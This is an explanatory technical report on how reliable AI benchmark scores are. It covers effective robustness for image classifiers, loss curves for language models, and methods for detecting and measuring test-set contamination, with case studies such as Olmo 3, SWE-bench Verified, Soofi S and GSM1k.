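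Now suppose the plane is logit(OOD) = 0.5 logit(x) + 0.5 logit(y) − 0.55. Since logit(0.75) is 1.099, the right-hand side is 0.203 + 0.549 − 0.55 = 0.202, and expit(0.202) is 0.550, so the gain disappears. The line and the plane are compatible, because an ImageNet-trained model with x = 0.60 would lie on both if it scored about 0.58 on the web images. The web-trained model scored 0.75 on those images, which the line does not take into account.

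To fit real planes, Shi and colleagues needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies. They trained some on between 5% and 50% of a dataset and others on mixtures of two datasets in varying proportions. YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so the researchers used a program to match the captions or tags to ImageNet class names. They then held out 50 images per class, which gave 22,550 test images for YFCC and 20,400 for LAION.

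The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. The one-test baseline uses CIFAR-10 in the first two rows and ImageNet in the others. CIFAR-10.2 is another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and CINIC-10 has the same ten classes with pictures taken from ImageNet. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions.

| Models trained on | OOD test | One ID test | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 |
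| ImageNet | CINIC-10 | 2.77 | −0.52 |
| YFCC | Average of four tests | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | Average of four tests | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |

The predictions also became much better with two ID tests instead of one. For the 107 models in the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness over ordinary image classifiers.

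### What the plane takes away

A plane can fit too easily because a model's accuracy on held-out LAION images, taken together with its ImageNet accuracy, largely reveals whether it trained on LAION. If LAION training did make models more robust, the plane could attribute that gain to the second ID score, and the results would not show it. The models trained on mixtures reduce this concern somewhat, since they lie close to the same plane as the others.

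Models that were not used to fit the plane are a better check. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that other researchers had trained on the full LAION-400M collection. With one ID test, these models had an effective robustness of 38.9 points on sketches and 39.8 on ImageNet-R. With two, it was −1.3 and 7.5. Most of the apparent gain disappeared, but 7.5 points is still a sizeable error in the plane's prediction. A method that averages a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning kept 10.2 points of effective robustness on sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this result, because it is unclear what the "training distribution" of an averaged model would be.

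CLIP classifies sketches better than ImageNet models do, and the plane shows that its results on familiar data, including sketches, are enough to predict this advantage. LAION contains many sketches and paintings, so a test of held-out LAION images probably contains some too, and subtracting the accuracy expected from that test subtracts part of the model's skill with sketches. The finding is therefore consistent with the retraining experiments, in which CLIP lost much of its accuracy on renditions once its training data no longer included any.

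The method is also more reliable for groups of models than for single models. Shi and colleagues ranked models by the one-test and two-test versions of effective robustness, then compared the rankings. For ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10.2, the rank correlation was only 0.15. For LAION models on ImageNet-V2, it was −0.49, so the two versions tended to put the models in opposite orders. Shi and colleagues recommend the two-test version for comparing models with different training data, and suggest using both versions together.

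Secrecy is the main obstacle for commercial systems, because each ID test has to come from a known training source. Each further source also requires training more models to fit the baseline. An outsider could use a sample of public web pages in place of a private collection, but a poor match would bring back the original error. The worse the match, the more robust the system would tend to look, so a developer could gain from disclosing nothing.

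### Where the line breaks or reverses

Some tests have no usable baseline. Miller and colleagues trained networks on the tumour-detection task from WILDS. Among networks with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. With that much variation among ordinary models, a network's scoring 10 points above the average is little evidence that it generalises unusually well.

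Small details of a test can determine whether the results fit a line. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images.

Test designers can also bend the line through their choice of images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than that network score near chance on it and that scores climb steeply for stronger models, so a single straight line would give wrong predictions for both groups.

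In other cases the line slopes downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several datasets where models with higher ID accuracy did worse on OOD data. Researchers often keep whichever version of a model has the best ID accuracy, which on such datasets means discarding the versions that generalise best.

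A downward slope can occur when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows mainly on grass and camels mainly on sand, and so classifies any animal on grass as a cow. Relying more on the background raises the model's ID accuracy but makes it do worse on camels standing on grass.

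Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label during training and less so at test time. When few training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The same reversal appeared with satellite images, and stopping training before the model had fitted the wrong labels prevented it. Larger training sets did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

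Effective robustness gives strange results when the line slopes downward. A model that improves on the ID test while its OOD accuracy stays the same gets a higher value, because the line now predicts a lower OOD accuracy for it.

### When a good fit is a warning

The method works best when the line is tight. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a tight upward line is a bad sign when an OOD benchmark is used, as it often is, to find out whether a model depends on spurious correlations. If a test reversed or removed those correlations, models that exploit them should do well on familiar data and badly on the test, and the upward line should disappear. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a test can expose such dependence and show that the line vanishes under them. Most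 of the leading datasets they audited still have the line, which suggests that the spurious correlations still help models on the supposedly unfamiliar data. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which spurious correlations help.

The criticism doesn't apply to every use of the line. ImageNet-V2 was an attempt to replicate the original ImageNet test, and its tight line is informative about small differences in image selection. But a model with zero effective robustness on such a test could still fail badly where a shortcut stops working.

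A test may also be too familiar because a system's pretraining data contained similar examples. This may be why CLIP scores highly on standard domain generalisation benchmarks without fine-tuning. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that a measure of how unfamiliar each domain is relative to the others separates the domains in these benchmarks poorly.

A positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across a whole test can also hide a negative one in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, describes OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of test examples on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, some of them containing more than half of the OOD examples. A search through thousands of images would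 find some by chance, so their existence alone proves little. Their size and the recognisable features their examples share are harder to dismiss. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives a medical example from this work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs).

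*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of other methods for predicting out-of-distribution performance, found that they also fail when the groups in a test set differ in a strong spurious correlation. It did not find this failure for groups without one.

### The same idea for language models

Boglioni and colleagues used a measure closely related to effective robustness when they fine-tuned OLMo2 and OPT models. Even the raw scores depended heavily on which OOD test they used. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

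For pretraining, researchers usually compare losses instead of accuracies. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text, so lower is better. On a test question, it depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different stages of training. In each set-up, test loss followed a curve of this form:

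L_test ≈ K · (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

L_train is the loss on general text of the kind used in pretraining. The two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted parameters. The curve serves the same purpose as the straight line for image classifiers.

The team then changed one factor at a time and retrained. Changing the pretraining data moved models onto a clearly different curve. Model size, the amount of text a model reads at once and the optimiser settings made almost no difference, and the method of splitting text into tokens made little difference. Even replacing Llama, a transformer like most current language models, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, had only a slight effect. The table shows average losses on five collections of general text and five tests, for models of about 420 million parameters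 trained on 8 billion tokens.

| Pretraining data | Llama: general text | Llama: tests | Mamba: general text | Mamba: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Training Llama on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu leaves its loss on general text at 3.58 but raises its test loss by 0.74. Switching between Llama and Mamba on the same data changes test loss by at most 0.16. So if two base models have the same loss on general text but different test results, the cause is more likely to be their data than their architectures.

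The effect of training data varies by test, which the average hides. FineWeb-Edu's advantage over C4 comes mostly from its being closer to one of the five tests, MMLU. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for its educational value, and MMLU consists of exam questions. Llama's loss on MMLU is 2.24 after FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after C4, which accounts for about five-sixths of the gap between the two averages. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, the C4 model does slightly better.

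These curves describe loss, which can improve long before accuracy does. One Mamba model never scored above chance on a hard science test, yet its loss on that test followed the curve throughout. The list of ingredients is also incomplete. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that sharing parameters between a model's input and output layers may shift the curve, and they cite work in which gradually adding layers during training shifted it.

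The study covers pretraining with standard methods, so it gives no baseline for a released system that has since been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An outsider would also need the probabilities the system assigns to fixed texts and text from its private training distribution. Regressing scores on pretraining compute requires less information, but it predicts the same score for a model trained on textbooks and a model trained on chat logs if both used the same amount of compute.

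## How can contamination be found, and how much does it raise scores?

Effective robustness adjusts for training data that resembled the test, but it can't correct for test questions that were in the training data, because a system may score well on those by remembering the answers. In the invented comparison, system A was known to have trained on near-copies of 50 of the 100 questions. For real systems, someone has to find the copies and then work out how many points they added.

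### Grades of contamination

MBPP is a benchmark of short Python exercises. One asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. Training data could include this exercise in several forms.

| Grade | What the training data contain | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Item with answer | The exercise and the benchmark's own solution, word for word | The exact answer |
| Item without answer | Only the text of the exercise | What the test asks and in what format |
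| Paraphrase | The exercise in other words or another language, perhaps with a solution | The answer, if the text includes one |
| Semantic duplicate | A different text that teaches the solution, such as a function in someone's code that does the same job | The method |

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination. This definition is very broad for beginners' exercises. Any programming course teaches how to flatten a list, for example, so it is hard to distinguish study material from contamination. Solving a hard contest problem may mostly require finding one idea, so a training item that contains the idea reveals much more of the solution.

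### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, testers usually look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that a test item shares with the data. *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents two small language models, describes a typical procedure. The tester marks every 13-token run in a question that also occurs in the training data, then calculates the share of the question's tokens in those runs. Questions below 20% count as clean and those at 80% or more as dirty. The tester then uses a statistical test to check whether the model's scores on these groups differ by more than chance. For the larger model, the difference on the reading benchmark DROP was statistically significant with runs of 13 tokens but not with runs of 20.

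Searching for short runs of matching text flags stock phrases, while searching for long runs misses lightly edited copies. Either search also misses overlap with datasets it leaves out. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-gram with the training data because both came from the same pool. The original script checked the other sources but skipped that pool, which the researchers assumed was only for evaluation. Removing the 175 questions shifted scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points across the study's differently trained models, so the overlap had also distorted the comparison between them.

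N-gram searches also miss most paraphrases and translations. To find these, researchers use embeddings to retrieve the training items closest to each test item, then have a person or a language model judge whether each pair is a duplicate. This works only if duplicates have similar embeddings and the judge recognises them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model, combines a search for shared 8-word phrases with embedding retrieval and a manual check of the closest matches, but states that these checks cannot rule out all leakage.

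### Duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran an embedding search on the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They embedded all of the data used to tune the model after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, they took 100 candidates per training dataset from the closest 0.1% of items. They used Gemini 3 Flash to flag semantic duplicates among these candidates and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the flagged ones. Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate.

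The team also labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Because of the missed pairs and the small sample of pretraining data, Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

False positives, however, raise the count, because a single flagged candidate is enough to count a problem as having a duplicate. With 100 candidates from each of five datasets for each problem, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.28% of candidates at random would flag about three-quarters of all problems. The second judge reduces this risk by an unknown amount. The results for the closest matches alone depend less on such errors. About 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate among their closest matches, far more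 than a 5.5% error rate could produce, but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems did.

The standard filters removed very few of the duplicate pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match of 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
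| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Most of these filters look for shared text, so they can't be expected to catch a different program that does the same job. A developer can therefore truthfully say it filtered its data against a benchmark even if the data still contain many semantic duplicates.

### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. They used the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. A program had generated each mystery from a tree of facts, and the team made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same facts. To make semantic duplicates for the other two benchmarks, they paraphrased ZebraLogic's logic-grid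 puzzles and had a model write alternative solutions for MBPP. As a control, they also fine-tuned on training items that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Exact duplicates: seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | Similar non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% | 68.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 22.9% |
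| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on that half and on the half with no duplicates in training. Rewritten stories raised accuracy almost as much as the originals, so the model evidently learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Part of the gain may come from the worked reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training items, because a better teacher model raised scores further. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and one combination of rewordings lowered it by more than 8 points.

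The team then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For MBPP, about 40% of candidates from the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, which implies that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given problem. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the parts of Olmo 3's data they searched. They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and copies of the same models on the same data with 500 examples replaced by duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. The table shows the difference in accuracy after ten passes through the data.

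| Base model | Gain on seen mysteries | Gain on unseen mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The Olmo result is the least reliable. After five passes, its two versions did equally well on unseen mysteries, and part of the later gap arose because the uncontaminated version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models already showed a significant gain after five passes.

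The estimated rate is also open to doubt. MBPP's test set has 257 problems. If duplicates of each problem made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, duplicates of MBPP alone would make up about a tenth of the training data, unless many items duplicated several problems at once. A rate estimated from beginners' programming exercises also may not hold for other benchmarks. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred duplicates among 10,000 fine-tuning examples can raise scores on unseen items by around 10 points, but weaker evidence that this has happened to any particular released system.

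### Shallow generalisation

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. To check for this, they gave each fine-tuned model a second test from a similar field. For MuSR, the second test was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it before fine-tuning and between 27.7% and 29.8% after training on duplicates. Guessing gives about 24%, close to the initial score, so the test might be too hard to show a real improvement in reasoning.

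The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python problems, where semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%. That gain transferred, so it was not shallow by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition. They acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend choosing ones on which the model scores well above chance.

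Even without good controls, the gains on unseen items make a common check for contamination unreliable. A tester who finds that half of a benchmark was in the training data may discard that half and trust the rest, or compare the two halves to estimate how much contamination raised the score. With exact duplicates of half of the MuSR mysteries in the training data, the comparison would show 87.9% on the contaminated half and 87.3% on the other. The tester would conclude that contamination raised the score by only 0.6 points, when it had raised the scores on both halves by more than 20 points.

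The unseen half may still be a fair test of other mysteries of the same kind, but it is a poor test of the wider reasoning ability the benchmark is supposed to represent. The same doubt applies to system A's 64% on the 50 questions it had not seen, because training on the other 50 may have helped there too.

### Testing a model without its data

For most commercial systems, outsiders must look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Oren, Meister and colleagues developed a test for one such sign, a preference for the order in which a benchmark's file lists its questions. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order and in many random orders. If the questions could equally well have come in any order, a model that never trained on the file is no more likely to favour the published order than any other. Without exposure to the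 file, the published order would have a 1 in 100 chance of getting a higher probability than all of 99 random ones.

This method gives a proper error rate, which few others do, but it works only if the file has no natural order, such as easy questions before hard ones. It misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions or if they came from scattered web pages. It also requires the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many companies do not provide.

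Membership inference tests whether each individual item was in the training data. The tester calibrates on text known to be in or out of that data, then computes the model's loss on each test item and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. But simple or conventional text also has a low loss. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), the losses of items in and out of the training data overlap heavily in modern language models, and small wording changes can alter the result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds that later training with reinforcement learning can erase the signal.

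*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods under realistic conditions and found that none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. This is a serious weakness because many benchmarks come with a training set that developers may legitimately use. A method can't establish that a developer broke the rules unless it can distinguish that set from the test set.

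Completion probes hide part of a test item and test whether the model can supply it. In one version, the hidden part is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Many wrong options are possible, so an exact match suggests that the question was in the model's training data. These probes can mislead when the prompt includes much of the item. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines their false positives and false negatives, and cites research by Liu and colleagues on models that complete passages word for word without having been explicitly trained on them.

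*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this problem by looking for test items that are entirely absent from the prompt. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, its options and the correct answer word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example". In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote were complete matches, in the same order as the test file.

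Of the other models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. All four models also produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but this is weak evidence of contamination because its sentences come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one can write the other. Strict matching can also miss a lot of contamination. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval, probably because many of the reference solutions are different.

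Contamination can show up in a coding agent's output as details from the hidden tests that score its work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes research by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 wrote out rules found only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor never did. The model could have guessed some of the rules, such as the vocal ranges in one music task, which are close to textbook knowledge. But when the researchers changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the model still followed the old rule, which guessing is much less likely to explain.

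### Comparing scores on two tests

All these methods look for exposure. ConStat, a method by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, looks for inflated scores. The tester picks a reference benchmark that measures the same ability but is unlikely to be contaminated, such as a paraphrased version or a newly written one like GSM1k. Other models take both tests, and the tester fits a curve f that predicts the score on the original from the score on the reference. For the model under suspicion,

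excess = score on the original − f(score on the reference)

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original and 64% on the reference. If models that score 64% on the reference usually score 66% on the original, the excess is 14 points. Resampling the questions shows how easily chance could produce an excess of this size. The logic is the same as for effective robustness, except that a positive excess is a bad sign here.

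*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that the method depends on a defensible reference and gives statistical evidence, not proof of a cause. If the reference is also contaminated, the excess shrinks. If the other models trained on the original too, f already includes their inflation. Duplicates can also improve a model on all questions of the same kind, as they did on MuSR. The model will then do better on a paraphrased or newly written version too, and the method will miss much of the gain.

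As with ImageNet-V2, one model's drop in score means little on its own. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a comparison on 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, so they are weak evidence that contamination raised either model's original score.

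### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks that human experts checked. Each task gives a model a real bug report or request from a public software project, along with the code from before the fix. The model must change the code to pass tests it can't see. Because the projects are public, the human-written fixes are too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

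OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated each reply for contamination. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. Staff also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

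GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a login function after a hint that quoted part of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another fix and quoted a comment from the code verbatim. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. Gemini's example is the most convincing, because the hint to GPT-5.2 nearly described the solution. OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had trained on some of the tasks. It published examples but no overall rate for each model, so the audit doesn't show which of the three was most contaminated.

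The audit also examined the quality of the tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description did not include. Flaws are probably more common in this sample than in the rest of the benchmark, because it consists of tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the sample were not reviewed.

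Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test accepts only a function with a particular unstated name, a capable programmer fails while a model that has memorised the original fix passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included the detail that a required parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. An expert on that software might also know this, so it is not clear that the model had memorised the task. If memorisation explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score.

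### From recall to inflated scores

A model's ability to recite a test question is good evidence that it saw the question in training, but a poor guide to how much its score rose as a result. The model may have been able to answer the question anyway, or its training data may have contained the question without the answer. It may also be able to recite the item only after 15 turns of prompting, which an ordinary test doesn't include. A model that recites nothing may still have benefited from training on a paraphrase.

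*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, this lowers ERNIE's average from 85.17 to 68.55, and ERNIE falls from first to last of the four models. MiMo loses 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. Marking a leaked item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak, which is unlikely to be true of every grade-school science question. The score is therefore a worst case for the leaked items that the probe found, and it does not correct for leaked items that the probe missed.

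The same figures also support a much smaller estimate of how much contamination raises scores. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE scored 98.6% overall, and the probe flagged 85.4% of the items as leaked. Its Anti-Hack score, which counts only correct answers to unflagged items, was 14.2%. Since 14.6% of the items were unflagged, ERNIE got about 97% of them right, compared with about 99% of the flagged ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it got about 86% of the unflagged items right and 92% of the flagged ones. The Anti-Hack method takes 84 points off ERNIE's OpenBookQA score, while the comparison between the two groups suggests that contamination added about 2 points. Neither estimate is conclusive. The probe may have missed items that were also in the training data, and training on the leaked items may have improved the model's performance on the rest.

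Olmo 3 is another case of heavy exposure with a modest gain in score. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles in the model's reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since fixed. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, during the previous stage, in whose data the team found no duplicates.

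The most direct way to measure how much contamination raises scores is to train the same model with and without the test items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) did this by adding copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the pretraining data of small models. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, but training on more fresh text reduced the effect. The same leaked test set can therefore raise two systems' scores by different amounts. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model.

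### Open data and unequal scrutiny

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, a language model with public training data. The developers had deliberately included rephrased questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks to teach the model the formats of the tests. This practice, called training on the test task, does not use the test questions themselves. But outsiders who looked through the data also found rephrased questions from the test set of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, including its widely reported Diamond subset.

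The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes the discovery of contamination in the model's training data and the correction, which the consortium published within two weeks of the release. GPQA has no training set, but the site that hosts it labels all of its questions "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it added the whole test to the training data, in English and in German translation. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model. The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison. The ranking did not change.

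The leak had not been apparent during training, when the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without a jump and at a rate similar to its progress on other tests. The consortium had originally reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. That lead doesn't measure how much the leaked questions raised the score, because the two models' training data differed in many other ways. The consortium now checks its training data against all its test questions, but if the check looks only for shared phrases, it may miss rephrased questions.

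One of the project's participants told The Decoder that the discovery shows the value of openness. But publishing data can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Anyone could search Soofi S's data for GPQA and Olmo 3's for ZebraLogic, and both developers had to make a public correction. A company that made the same mistakes with secret data might never have to, and its score would remain unchanged. Which models are known to be contaminated therefore depends partly on which ones outsiders could examine. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to assume that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would discourage the transparency that made their study possible.

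When a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders can run only some checks for contamination. They could have ERNIE's base model generate as much text as they like and match it against test files, but they couldn't search its training data for paraphrases. If a model is available only as an online service, the checks they can run depend on what the service allows. For example, some of OpenAI's probes of Claude and Gemini supplied the opening words of the model's own reply, which not every service allows.

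A developer could reduce this imbalance without releasing its data by publishing measurements of train-test overlap, which none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index did adequately. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests that auditors should record what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector, how often it raises false alarms, and how long before the model's training cutoff the benchmark was released. The kind of contamination matters most when comparing two reports, because a developer that searches only for 13-grams will report less overlap than one that also searches for semantic duplicates, even if their training data are identical.

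## Do new, private or generated tests solve the problem?

Because contamination checks miss so much, many evaluators try to use questions that no system has trained on. They write new questions after the systems' training data ends, keep the questions secret so that they don't reach the web pages that developers collect, or use templates to generate variants of old questions that probably have no exact copies online. But a system may still have trained on very similar questions, and the new test may be harder or easier than the one it replaces.

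### Writing GSM8K again

OpenAI released the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K in 2021, and it soon became one of the most popular tests of language models. To find out how far its popularity had inflated scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a similar number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in numerical size.

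As with ImageNet-V2, a drop in score would mean little if the new test were harder. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, that check could miss a small difference in difficulty, but it gives no sign that GSM1k is harder.

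Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test, GSM1k, than on GSM8K. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models scored lower, whatever their size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap could come from memorised answers, imperfect matching between the tests, unmeasured difficulty in GSM1k, or a model's reliance on GSM8K's style. But a harder test should lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts, so greater difficulty doesn't easily explain why scores fell in some families and not in others.

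Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. One Mistral model trained to reason about maths had one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had almost no gap. Developers may also have inflated GSM8K scores without training on the test itself, by collecting similar problems for training or by keeping whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

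A model that scores lower on new problems can still do more than recite memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Changing the names and numbers

Templates can produce new test problems much more cheaply than human annotators can. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, plus rules that kept the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis.

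| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
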